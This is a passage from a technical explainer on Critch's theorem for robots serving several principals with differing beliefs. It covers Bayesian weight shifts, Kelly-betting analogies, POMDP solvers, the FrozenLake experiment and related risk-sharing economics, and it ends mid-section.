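If a region is round, a line touching its edge can't be tilted without cutting into the region, because there are no corners. Lin and colleagues give the example of a disk. Its rightmost point is Pareto optimal, because every other point is worse for Alice. But the only line that touches the disk there without cutting into it is vertical, so Bob's weight has to be zero. Critch's setting avoids this, because the robot's work ends after a fixed number of steps. For problems that go on forever, Grand-Clément proves that the region is convex and includes its edge, but he doesn't show that it has finitely many corners when the principals' models differ.

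The "only if" half has a second gap, because the rule applies to every history, including those that the policy makes impossible. Consider a robot with the instructions "Use brass, then steel. If you used steel first, use steel again." The last instruction breaks the rule as long as Alice has any weight, because the robot should try brass after the steel key fails. But the robot never uses steel first, so the instruction makes nobody worse off, and the policy is still Pareto optimal. Grand-Clément makes the general point that an optimal policy need not act well in situations it never reaches.

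With the strong definition, and with finitely many states, actions, observations and steps, the theorem therefore comes in two halves:

- If a policy follows the rule at every history, for some initial weights that are all above zero, it is Pareto optimal.
- If a policy is Pareto optimal, it has initial weights, all above zero, for which it follows the rule at every history that at least one principal thinks it could reach.

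The first half requires the policy to follow the rule at every history, because a poor plan for what to do after an untried action can make that action look worse than it is. The second half covers only reachable histories, but this restriction matters little, because we can make any Pareto-optimal policy follow the rule at unreachable histories too without changing either principal's expected utility.

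As Critch and Russell note, the policy can do anything at a history that both principals gave a probability of zero. Suppose both keys have failed and the robot gets a third attempt at the shed. Alice gave this history a probability of zero because she was certain of the brass key, and Bob gave it zero because he was certain of the steel one. Both terms in the rule are then zero whatever the robot does, so every action maximizes the sum. The same happens if the only principal who thought the history possible has a weight of zero, which is why the rule allowed "steel both times".

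If the robot observes something to which Alice and Bob both gave a probability of zero, it could break down the door or sit idle, and the policy would be equally good by both priors. To get sensible behavior in that case, they can write separate instructions for it or avoid giving a probability of zero to anything the robot might observe.

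## How weight moves, and how far this is betting

To find the current weights, the robot multiplies each initial weight by the probability that principal gave to everything observed so far. That probability is a product with one factor per observation: the chance the principal gave it, in light of what came before. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to follow. If c₁ and c₂ are Alice's and Bob's current weights, then

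ln(c₁/c₂) = ln(w₁/w₂) + the sum over observations so far of ln(Alice's probability for the observation / Bob's probability for it)

The left-hand side is the *log odds* of the current weights. It starts at the log odds of the initial weights. Each observation then adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the probability one principal gave it divided by the probability the other gave it. Rescaling the weights to sum to one doesn't change the log odds, because it divides both weights by the same number.

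Suppose Alice gives every week an 80% chance of being dry and Bob gives every week 30%. A dry week adds ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, to the log odds of Alice's weight against Bob's, and a wet week subtracts ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25. If they start with equal weights, two dry weeks and a wet one bring the log odds to 0.71, whatever order the weeks come in. Alice's weight is then 0.67, about twice Bob's.

A principal can lose all their weight in one step only by assigning zero probability to something that then happens. That loss is permanent because later steps only multiply the weight. Otherwise, even a tiny weight can recover.

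### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Suppose the robot watches someone toss a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Alice gives heads a 70% chance on every toss, and Bob gives it 50%. Each head adds ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 to the log odds in Alice's favour, and each tail subtracts ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.511. A tail costs her more than a head gains her, but heads come up more often, so the average change per toss is

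0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082

in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Odds of 1000 to 1 correspond to log odds of 6.91, so from equal weights Alice reaches them after about 84 tosses.

Luck can greatly change the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's. In 84 tosses, a typical result of 59 heads would give Alice about 1,200 times Bob's weight, but 54 heads would give her only 17 times his weight. After ten tosses there is still a 35% chance that Bob has the larger weight.

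The average change of 0.082 is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of Bob's forecast from the true odds. To compute it, divide the true probability of each outcome by Bob's forecast, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average the results under the true odds. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) proves that the average change equals this divergence at every step for any pair of priors, including ones whose forecasts change with new observations.

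If neither principal is right, the average change is the difference between their two divergences, and weight moves towards the principal with the smaller one. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Alice and Bob are each off by ten percentage points, but Bob's divergence is slightly smaller, so he gains 0.0024 nats per toss on average and ends up with nearly all the weight. He needs about 2,800 tosses to reach 1000 to 1.

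### When the worse predictor keeps a share

With the 70% coin, Bob's weight goes to zero because he never learns. He is certain that the coin is fair, so his weight relative to Alice's shrinks by the same factor, on average, with each toss. He would do better if he started out less certain. The table shows Alice's odds against Bob for three possible priors of his, if they start with equal weights.

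| Bob's prior | After 100 tosses, 70 heads | After 10,000 tosses, 7,000 heads | Bob's weight in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain that heads has a 50% chance | 3,700 to 1 | more than 10³⁵⁷ to 1 | zero |
| 50% and 70% equally likely | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | one third |
| every bias equally likely | 8.8 to 1 | 87 to 1 | zero, but slowly |

In the second row, Bob's probability for any run of tosses is half of Alice's plus half of what a fair coin would give. His probability is therefore always at least half of hers, so her odds can never exceed 2 to 1, however many tosses there are.

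In the third row, Bob's forecasts approach 70% as he sees more tosses, but he still loses everything in the end. Hart and Rinott (2022) find in *Posterior Probabilities* that, for a broad family of problems with a continuous prior, the expected probability density a Bayesian assigns to the true value grows in proportion to √n after n observations. When Bob's prior is uniform, that density equals Alice's odds against him, so a hundred times as many tosses multiplies her expected odds by about ten.

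Bob's forecasts must therefore approach the truth fast enough. To measure this, we can use the squared *Hellinger distance* between two forecasts p and q for a coin:

(√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))²

Huttegger and colleagues restate a classical theorem by Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev for two-outcome observations, assuming that neither prior gives any finite run a probability of zero. The sum of the squared differences between Bob's forecasts and the true probabilities, taken over all tosses, is certain to be finite if and only if Bob's prior never ruled out the truth, meaning that every event he gave a probability of zero also has a true probability of zero. *Countable state shifts and uniqueness of g-measures* shows that the log likelihood ratio settles at a finite value exactly when this sum is finite, in which case Bob keeps a positive share of the weight for ever.

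The relevant events can concern the whole infinite run of tosses, such as "the share of heads settles at 70%". A Bob who is certain the coin is fair gives this event zero probability, even though he thinks any finite sequence of tosses is possible. A Bob with a uniform prior over the coin's bias also gives it zero, because 70% is one point among infinitely many. Only the Bob who gave some prior probability to a bias of exactly 70% gives the event a positive probability.

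The total squared distances are consistent with this. If Bob is certain the coin is fair, the squared distance is 0.042 on every toss, so the total grows without limit. If he starts with a uniform prior, it averages about 1/(4n) on toss n, and the total still grows without limit, though very slowly, because the sum of 1/n does. If he starts out undecided between 50% and 70%, the squared distance shrinks so quickly that the total is finite.

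When both principals treat the observations as independent, Bob is either certain to keep a positive share or certain to lose everything. This follows from a theorem by Kakutani, restated in *Information divergences and likelihood ratios of Poisson processes and point patterns* (2024). Luck can matter if Bob's forecasts depend on past observations. Suppose he thinks the first toss reveals what kind of coin it is, and forecasts a 70% chance of heads on every later toss if it lands heads, or 50% if it lands tails. He then has a 70% chance of keeping a share, because he keeps one if the first toss lands heads and loses everything if it lands tails.

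Huttegger and colleagues also cite a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins that if Bob's prior never ruled out the truth, his forecasts converge to the true odds, even for events that depend on the whole infinite future. So if Alice knows the true odds and Bob is certain to keep a share, they end up making the same predictions, and new observations no longer shift the weights. A similar condition helps decide which traders survive in a market, as a later section explains.

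All of this assumes that the coin has a true probability of landing heads. Vovk (2007) drops this assumption in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*. He gives each of two forecasters a sceptic, who starts with one unit of money, bets at that forecaster's odds and never risks more than they have. Suppose the forecasters' differences, measured much as above, add up to infinity, and the second forecaster never gives zero probability to something the first thinks possible. The sceptics then have a joint strategy that makes at least one of them infinitely rich, whatever happens. So if Alice and Bob go on disagreeing this much, a gambler who never risks more than they have could exploit the odds of at least one of them without limit.

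Bob's sceptic could use Alice's forecasts to bet. Each step would then multiply the sceptic's money by Alice's probability for what happened, divided by Bob's. If the sceptic started with one unit, the money would always equal the likelihood ratio.

### Why each principal expects to gain weight

When Alice and Bob choose the policy, neither knows who will predict better. Based on their own prior, each expects their own weight to rise or stay the same.

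To prove this, let Alice's current weight be c, and let p and q be the probabilities that she and Bob give to a possible next observation. Let m = cp + (1 − c)q be the weighted average of the two, which is also the observation's probability in the mixture problem. If the observation occurs, Alice's weight becomes cp/m. To find the weight she expects, we multiply this by her own probability p and add up over all possible observations:

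Σ p · (cp/m) = c · Σ p²/m = c · [1 + Σ (p − m)²/m]

The last step follows from expanding the square, because the p's and the m's each sum to one. Squares are never negative, so the result is at least c. If both principals have some weight, it equals c only when they make the same forecast. The same proof works for Bob and at every later history, so neither ever expects to lose weight. In Hart and Rinott's version of the result, a Bayesian's probability for a true hypothesis rises on average with each informative observation.

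In the original cake example, Alice gives red a probability of 90% and Bob gives it 10%. If their initial weights are equal, Alice expects her own weight to be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after the robot sees the cake, and Bob expects the same for his. They can't both be right, since the weights always sum to one. Someone who used the averaged probabilities m would expect no change in either weight.

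With three or more principals, one principal can also expect another's weight to rise. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a weight of one third and think the cake is red with probability 60%, 10% and 65% respectively. Alice expects her own weight to rise to 0.364 and Carol's to rise to 0.374. She thinks Carol's forecast is slightly wrong, but she also thinks the cake is probably red, and in that case Carol gains more than Alice.

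This rise in expected weight helps explain why both principals would sign, because neither sees the shifting weights as a concession. Critch and Russell write that the process lets each principal expect to benefit from being right. Each principal always expects to gain weight, but may still expect less utility than under fixed weights. In the version of the cake example where each is only 60% confident and Alice's initial weight is 0.6, Bob expects his weight to rise from 0.4 to 0.42, but his expected utility is 12, compared with 20 if the weights stayed fixed. Bob should therefore consider his expected utility as well as his expected weight before he signs.

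### A market that moves money the same way

Critch describes the policy as settling a bet at every step. In his example, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. It makes sense for Alice to ask the robot to favour her if they appear and to favour Bob if they don't. A policy isn't Pareto optimal if it could settle another bet that both would welcome.

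This doesn't explain the size of the stakes. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, noticed in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* (2021) that the weights move exactly as money would among gamblers who follow the *Kelly criterion*. This rule tells a gambler to stake the fraction of their money that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. If a ticket costs m dollars and pays one dollar when an event happens, a gambler who gives the event a probability p greater than m should spend the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their money on tickets.

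We can check this by giving Alice and Bob $50 each to bet on the cake's colour. The average of their probabilities for red, weighted by how much money each has, is 0.5, so a ticket on red costs 50 cents. Alice should stake (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%, of her money on red, which is $40. Bob should stake $40 on green. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with $90 and Bob with $10. Her share of the money is then 0.9, the same as her current weight after the robot sees red.

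Demski also explains why the two match. Suppose each gambler divides all their money between the two colours in proportion to their beliefs. Alice puts $45 on red and $5 on green, and Bob does the reverse. If the cake is red, the gamblers share the whole $100 in proportion to their stakes on red, so Alice gets $90 and Bob gets $10. Each person's stake on red is their money times their probability for red, so dividing the pot in proportion to these stakes is the same calculation as Bayes' rule.

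The weights continue to match the bettors' money over many bets. Suppose Alice and Bob now bet on a second cake with the same beliefs as before. A ticket on red costs 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 cents. If the cake is green, Alice's money is multiplied by 0.1/0.18 and falls to $50. The weights are also equal again after one red cake and one green one.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) had already proved the market version in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. When everyone bets by the Kelly criterion, the price m that balances bets on the two sides is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. The wealth of a bettor who gave the event probability p is then multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't, as in Bayes' rule.

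Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 such bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened, only because money moved from less accurate bettors to more accurate ones.

Their paper includes a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes. A forecaster's score is the sum of −ln of the probability they gave to each outcome that occurred, so a lower score is better. The market's total score exceeds that of any bettor i by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the bettor's initial share of the money, because a larger gap would require that bettor to own more money than the whole market holds. For a robot whose two principals start with equal weights, the total score of the averaged probabilities m is therefore never more than 0.69 nats worse than the better predictor's,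 however long the robot runs. The guarantee covers only prediction, not how well the robot serves either principal.

Under other ways of betting, Alice's and Bob's shares of the money do not match the weights. A gambler who wants the highest average winnings would stake everything, so after a red cake Alice would have all $100 and Bob could never bet again. Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, to be safe. If Alice and Bob each stake half of it, Alice ends up with $70 instead of $90. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that gamblers who stake a fraction bet as if they were staking the full Kelly amount with beliefs partway between their own and the market's.

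The market proof also assumes that nobody considers how their own bets affect the price. This is reasonable in a large market, but Alice and Bob each have half the money and could easily move the price. If the robot calculates the weights from what they tell it, they may gain by misreporting their beliefs, as a later section discusses.

### Would a self-interested principal make these bets?

Demski had long accepted the explanation that principals bet weight because they are confident in their beliefs, but when he looked at how much they bet, he concluded that the amounts don't make sense for each principal individually. Someone who bets by the Kelly criterion behaves as if their utility were the logarithm of their wealth. Here weight takes the place of wealth, so a principal would gain as much utility when their weight rises from 0.01 to 0.02 as when it rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

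In *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Demski examines several other common defences of the criterion. One is that staking everything makes sense for a single bet but leads to ruin over many. He replies that someone who wants the highest average wealth should still stake everything every time, because with independent bets the average of the product of the returns is the product of their averages. Almost every such gambler goes broke, but the few who keep winning become so rich that the average is still higher. Someone who finds this foolish probably doesn't have utility proportional to money. Another defence is that the criterion gives the best typical outcome, such as the best median. Demski answers that maximizing the median ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. He accepts that no other strategy beats a Kelly bettor more than half the time, which could matter to someone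 who mainly wants to be richer than everyone else.

Weight is even less likely than money to have logarithmic value, because small changes in it often don't affect what the robot does. In the cake example, Alice's share changes only when her weight crosses 1/3 or 2/3, so she should care only about crossing these thresholds. If she is 90% confident and can bet weight at even odds, a stake of 0.2 gets her the same cake as the Kelly stake of 0.4, so she has no self-interested reason to prefer the Kelly stake.

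In the original example this doesn't matter, because the rule divides the cake the same way self-interest would. If we raise the value of half a cake from 20, Alice and Bob each prefer the bet until the value reaches 27, which is also where the rule switches from the bet to splitting the cake.

However, when the initial weights are unequal, the rule can make a bet that a self-interested person would refuse. In the version with 60% confidence and initial weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Bob's weight falls to 0.31 if the cake is red, and he loses his half. If the cake is green, his weight rises to 0.5, but he still gets only half. If he could refuse the bet and keep his weight at 0.4, he would get half the cake whatever its color. The rule makes the bet anyway because Alice's expected gain of 6, multiplied by her initial weight, is 3.6, while Bob's expected loss of 8, multiplied by his, is only 3.2.

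Demski calls these bets altruistic because a principal makes them for the good of the group. But we can also explain Bob's part without altruism, because his self-interest matters when he and Alice negotiate the initial weights. He could have held out for a weight between 3/7 and 4/7, and the robot would then always split the cake. Once they settle on 0.6 and 0.4, the rule determines every later shift, including some that Bob would turn down if he could decide on each one separately.

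Demski says weights are more like prices or exchange rates than like money. Suppose Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1. Alice doesn't spend any weight when the robot does what she wants. If it gives her a whole cake on Monday and learns nothing new overnight, her weight is still 0.9 on Tuesday, whereas a gambler who spent $90 on a cake would have to earn the money again. Likewise, Bob doesn't build up credit when decisions go against him. His weight rises only if the robot observes something that he predicted better than Alice did.

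## Computing such a policy, and the gridworld experiment

Updating the weights is easy, since each observation takes one multiplication per principal. Choosing the best action is much harder, because it depends on what the robot will do later, which depends on future observations and how they will change the weights. Since the mixture problem is a single POMDP, the robot can use standard methods for solving POMDPs.

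### One belief for both principals

In the mixture problem, the robot knows neither how the hidden coin landed nor what state the world is in. It therefore keeps a probability b(j, s) for every pair of a principal j and a state s from that principal's model. After taking action a and observing o, it computes

new b(j, s′) = P_j(o | s′) × the sum over s of P_j(s′ | s, a) · b(j, s)

and rescales the results to sum to one.

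Suppose Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that a roof beam is rotten, and Bob thinks the chance is 10%. They agree that the ceiling would look damp with probability 80% if the beam were rotten and 20% if it were sound. The robot then sees a damp ceiling.

| Principal and state | Before | Probability of damp | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, rotten | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.594 |
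| Alice, sound | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.149 |
| Bob, rotten | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.079 |
| Bob, sound | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.178 |

A single update changes both the principals' weights and their beliefs. Alice's two rows now add up to 0.74, her new weight. The rotten-beam row makes up 80% of that total, which is the probability Alice would give a rotten beam after seeing the ceiling. Bob's weight has fallen to 0.26, and his probability for a rotten beam has risen to 31%.

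The robot can then plan from this belief alone, without storing its history, as long as utility is a sum of per-step utilities. Otherwise, we have to add the relevant history to the state before we can use a standard solver, which makes the problem larger.

### Point-based value iteration

The cake robot's choice after it has seen the colour illustrates what a solver does. If Alice's current weight is c, giving her everything scores 30c, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − c). Each score is a straight line in c, and the robot picks the option whose line is highest at the current value of c.

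A longer plan also has a list of values, one for every pair (j, s), and its score is the average of those values weighted by the robot's belief. An exact solver starts with one-step plans and builds longer ones by combining a first action with a follow-up plan for every possible observation. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and over 14 million four-step plans. The solver can discard plans that are never best, but identifying those plans also takes time.

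Desai, Critch and Russell used an approximate method, point-based value iteration, which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, describe in detail. It looks for good plans only at selected beliefs:

1. Choose a small set of beliefs, such as the one the robot starts with.
2. At each belief, consider every action. Work out which belief each possible observation would lead to, and pick the stored plan that scores best there.
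3. Store only the best combination of action and follow-up plans for each belief.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to plan further ahead.
5. Add beliefs that the robot could reach from the ones already in the set, and go through the steps again.

The solver stores at most one plan per belief, so the number of plans no longer explodes as the horizon grows. Time per round grows at most with the square of the number of states and the square of the number of beliefs. Pineau and colleagues solved problems with about a thousand states, roughly ten times as many as older methods could handle.

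The accuracy of the result depends on which beliefs are chosen. Pineau and colleagues prove that the error is at most (R_max − R_min) · δ / (1 − γ)², where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step, δ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest chosen belief, and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. If γ is 0.95 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 20, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 0.05.

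Covering the possible beliefs that closely takes much more computation as principals are added. Even if the robot always sees the state, it has to plan for every combination of weights. If we space the weights 0.01 apart, there are 101 combinations for two principals, 5,151 for three and 176,851 for four. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies problems of this kind, in which the agent sees the state but not which of several models applies. It gives a running time for point-based value iteration that is exponential in the number of models. It also cites a proof that exact planning for these problems is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

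The difficulty may not last long if the principals disagree strongly. Suppose that after every action, in every state, any two models differ by at least δ in the probability they give to some event. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one of L models is correct, the agent can identify it with error probability ε after about log(L/ε)/δ² steps. From then on, a robot with several principals would plan almost entirely for one of them.

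### What a look at the cake is worth

A planner will spend resources on an observation if the observation could change what it does next. A robot that served only Alice or only Bob would ignore the cake's colour, so it would spend no resources on observing it.

Suppose the robot serves both principals with equal weights. If it can't see the colour, it does best to split the cake, and each principal expects 20. If it can see the colour, it makes the bet, and each expects 27. Alice and Bob would each give up to 7 units of utility to fit the robot with a colour sensor, although neither cares about the colour and the sensor produces no extra cake. Similarly, whoever held the stakes in Critch and Russell's $100 bet on a birth year would have a reason to buy an encyclopedia.

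The solver finds this without special instruction. In the mixture problem, red and green each have a probability of 0.5. Seeing red moves Alice's weight to 0.9, where the best action scores 30 × 0.9 = 27. Seeing green moves Bob's weight to 0.9 and gives the same score. If the robot doesn't look, both weights stay at 0.5 and the best score is 20. Plotted against Alice's weight, the best score is the highest of several straight lines, so spreading her weight around its current value can't lower the average best score. A free observation therefore never lowers the weighted sum that the robot maximizes.

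But if Alice and Bob are each only 60% confident, the robot splits the cake whatever it sees, so the sensor is worth nothing. When their confidence p is above 2/3, the sensor is worth 30p − 20 to each of them.

The robot may also use the sensor when one principal would rather it didn't. In the earlier case with 60% confidence and initial weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, acting on the colour raises the weighted sum by 0.4 but lowers Bob's expected utility by 8. The robot would therefore use the sensor even if doing so reduced each principal's utility by 0.3, while Bob would give up as much as 8 units of utility to keep it covered.

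### The FrozenLake experiment

Desai and colleagues built an agent of this kind and ran it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a small simulated task in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal. The agent can move north, south, east or west, and it always sees where it is. The modified grid has two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2, in the top right corner, and believes that each move fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the agent on an unintended neighbouring square.

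Because the agent sees its position, its belief is a single number, Principal 1's current weight. The researchers computed a policy using 331 belief points, then ran it in each principal's version of the world.

In the world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1 and Principal 2 a probability of 0.8, so each successful move multiplied the odds in Principal 1's favour by 1.25. By frame 9 the agent had made eight such moves, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.25⁸, or about 6. If the two principals had started with equal weights, Principal 1's weight would have been 0.86 at that point. The agent then turned downwards and went to goal 1.

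In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

The second run was so short because Principal 1 was certain that the agent would not slip. If Principal 1 had allowed a 1% chance of slipping, the first slip would have divided the odds by 20, and about 15 successful moves would have restored them. The outcome also depended on luck. Even if Principal 2 is right about the ice, there is a 17% chance of eight successful moves in a row, in which case the agent could turn towards goal 1 under the same policy before any slip. A later slip would send it back, unless it had already reached goal 1.

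Desai and colleagues also wanted to know how the losing principal would feel about the agreement as each run progressed, since a principal who expects little from the agent may be tempted to quit. At each point in the two runs, they simulated 100 continuations in the losing principal's version of the world, starting from the agent's current position and weights. They averaged the rewards to estimate what that principal would expect from then on.

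In the world without slips, Principal 2 kept expecting a good chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, and then its estimate fell sharply. It had lost weight with every move before that, but it still believed a slip was likely, and a single slip would have given it all the weight. In the slippery world, Principal 1's expectation collapsed after the first move.

One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues asked for more experiments, including tasks in which the agent can't see the full state. Another noted that the grid has very few states and that each principal's model of it is fully observable, and suggested looking at planning methods that don't need exact probabilities.

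The objection about full observability is the most important of these. The theorem is already proved, but an experiment can show whether an approximate solver can handle the mixture problem. In FrozenLake, the solver never had to track each principal's beliefs about a hidden state, which the robot in the roof beam example had to do. The experiment also had no fixed-weight agent for comparison, so the results don't show how much either principal gained from shifting weights.

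The same reviewer's complaint that the agent doesn't learn by trial and error is harder to address than it may seem. Trial and error would teach the agent how slippery the ice is, but not how slippery Principal 2 thinks it is. If the agent used what it learned to serve both principals, it would break the rule that it must judge each principal's interests using that principal's own model. It would have to learn the principals' priors from the principals themselves, which Critch lists as an open problem. For utility functions, he points to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot works out what a person wants while the person may act to teach it. He thinks a machine should probably learn the priors in some way too.

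### Work since 2018

Most later research on agents with several principals assumes that the principals agree about how the world works. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), for example, gives each stakeholder a separate reward function but uses one set of transition probabilities for all. Under this assumption, fixed weights are enough for Pareto optimality.

Weights can also shift for other reasons. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) considers principals who share a world model but differ in patience. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at a cost of $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Alice values each year's income at 2/3 of the previous year's, and Bob at 1/3. Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, while the policy with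 the highest total value waits two years and then expands. Bob's weight relative to Alice's halves every year because he is less patient. This happens whatever the agent observes, whereas in Critch's theorem the shift depends on the observations.

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, come closer to Critch's problem. They consider experts who disagree about how to model something, such as the conservation of an endangered bird, and let each expert's model have its own probabilities and rewards. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result across the models. To find it, they imagine an adversary who chooses the probability of each model to hurt the agent as much as possible.

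These probabilities play the same role as Critch's initial weights, so the resulting policy also solves the mixture problem for one particular set of weights. In the cake example, that policy would be the bet, since no policy gives both Alice and Bob more than 27. The method requires everyone's rewards to be on the same scale, because otherwise an expert who uses large numbers can distort the result.

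Their experiments give some idea of how hard larger cases would be. In a 99-state task where a robot collects rocks, their point-based solver needed 21 minutes for two models and hadn't finished after an hour for three. On a smaller grid, solving two models together took about twice as long as solving them separately, three took 18 times as long, and four took 65 times as long. One version of the bird problem with three states and three experts took 34 minutes, and adding a fourth expert or a fourth state pushed it past the one-hour limit. The problem should be easier with fixed initial weights, because the solver then needs an accurate answer for only one starting belief. Bovy and colleagues measure running times and worst-case rewards, but don't examine how influence shifts between the experts.

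Reinforcement learning in simulation might reach larger problems. At the start of each practice run, a program would toss the hidden coin, simulate the chosen principal's version of the world, and train a policy with memory on that principal's utility. The policy must not see the rewards, because they could reveal how the coin landed. Kwon and colleagues study problems in which the agent does see its rewards and uses them as evidence about which model applies. They prove that even with this evidence, an agent that doesn't know the models at the start may need on the order of (SA)^M practice runs for S states, A actions and M models. With 16 states and 4 actions, that is about 4,000 runs for two models and 260,000 for three. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of Critch's theorem on anything larger than FrozenLake.

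## The same law in risk sharing and markets

Decades before Critch's paper, economists studied people who disagree about the future and must divide a good among themselves. They found that influence shifts in the same way in this simpler setting, which doesn't require a solver.

### Sharing a harvest

Suppose Alice and Bob own an orchard that yields 100 crates of apples a year, whatever the weather. In spring they agree on how to divide the crates if the summer is dry and how to divide them if it is wet. Alice thinks the chance of a dry summer is 80%, and Bob thinks it is 30%. Each of them values an extra crate less the more crates they already have.

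If their agreement is Pareto optimal, it maximizes w_A E_A + w_B E_B for some initial weights, by the same convexity argument as before. Let P_A and P_B be the probabilities they gave to what has happened, such as a dry summer. Write u′ for *marginal utility*, the extra utility per crate from a very small additional amount. If we move a little from Bob to Alice in this case only, the sum changes at the rate

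w_A P_A u_A′(c_A) − w_B P_B u_B′(c_B)

where c_A and c_B are the crates each receives. At the best division this is zero, because otherwise moving a little more one way or the other would raise the sum. Therefore

u_A′(c_A) / u_B′(c_B) = (w_B P_B) / (w_A P_A)

The right-hand side is Bob's current weight divided by Alice's. When Alice's weight rises, she gets more crates, which lowers her marginal utility until the two sides are equal again. The same condition holds for the cake that the robot could cut anywhere. A share x was worth 50x − 20x², so its marginal utility is 50 − 40x, and solving the equation gives the earlier formula, 1.5p − 0.25.

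If both have logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1/c, and the condition becomes c_A/c_B = w_A P_A / (w_B P_B). Each person's share of the harvest then equals their current weight. With other utility functions, the shares respond more or less strongly to the same weights. The table uses equal initial weights and a marginal utility of 1/c^γ, where γ measures how quickly extra crates lose value.

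| γ | Alice's crates after a dry summer | Alice's crates after a wet summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 8 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 73 | 22 |
| 2 | 62 | 35 |
| 5 | 55 | 44 |

Alice's current weight is 0.73 after a dry summer and 0.22 after a wet one in every row.

Alice and Bob could reach the same division by trading claims on future apples. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a lecture from the open teaching project QuantEcon, shows that a competitive market produces the same allocation as a planner with suitable weights. In the market, each person's initial weight is the value of what they own at market prices. In the lecture's example, two people split a fixed total each period, and the first person's income is a random share of it. She thinks her share will average one half, while the other person thinks it will average five sevenths. Her initial weight is 10/17, or 0.59, because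 his optimism about her share raises the price of her future income.

### Wilson's syndicates

Karl Borch derived general results on efficient risk sharing in 1962. In *The theory of syndicates* (1968), Robert Wilson studied groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff, and he allowed members to hold different beliefs. Wilson related this work to Harsanyi's and to Albert Madansky's study of groups whose members have the same utility function but different probabilities.

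When does such a group act like one person with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities? Logarithmic utility gives a simple case. If Alice and Bob divide a total of x crates by their current weights, the contribution to the weighted sum is

(w_A P_A + w_B P_B) · ln x + a term that does not depend on x

So when they choose what to plant, they act like one person with logarithmic utility whose probabilities are the weighted averages of theirs. With equal initial weights, the average probability of a dry summer is 55%. Suppose a new variety would yield 160 crates in a dry summer and 60 in a wet one. If each chose alone, Alice would plant it and Bob would keep the old trees. Together they should plant it, since its expected utility is 0.55 × ln 160 + 0.45 × ln 60 ≈ 4.63, compared with ln 100 ≈ 4.61 for the old trees.

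This is consistent with the failure of averaged beliefs in the cake example. The syndicate can use the average to choose which total to aim for, but it must still use each member's own probabilities to divide that total. If Alice and Bob also used the averaged belief to divide the apples, they would split every harvest equally and give up the bet that both want.

In the logarithmic case the sharing rule is linear. After a dry summer, for example, Alice gets 73% of the crates, however many there are. Wilson's main result was that a group with different beliefs can act as one person only if its sharing rule is linear. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*. Linear sharing is sufficient, but it is necessary only if the group must act as one person whatever its members believe.

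### Who ends up with the harvest

Over many years, the likelihood ratio usually moves far in one direction, and economists asked what happens to the people whose beliefs it moves against. In 1992, Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that if everyone saves by the same rule, those who invest to maximize expected log wealth, as a Kelly bettor would, end up with all the wealth. If nobody invests this way, an accurate forecaster may lose to an inaccurate one.

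Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let people choose how much to save. He found that if they all have the same *discount factor*, the number that multiplies the value of consumption for each period of delay, the accurate forecasters prosper most and the market drives the others out. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to every Pareto-optimal allocation. A person *vanishes* if their consumption tends to zero and *survives* otherwise, and which of these happens depends only on discount factors and beliefs.

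Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, set out the conditions:

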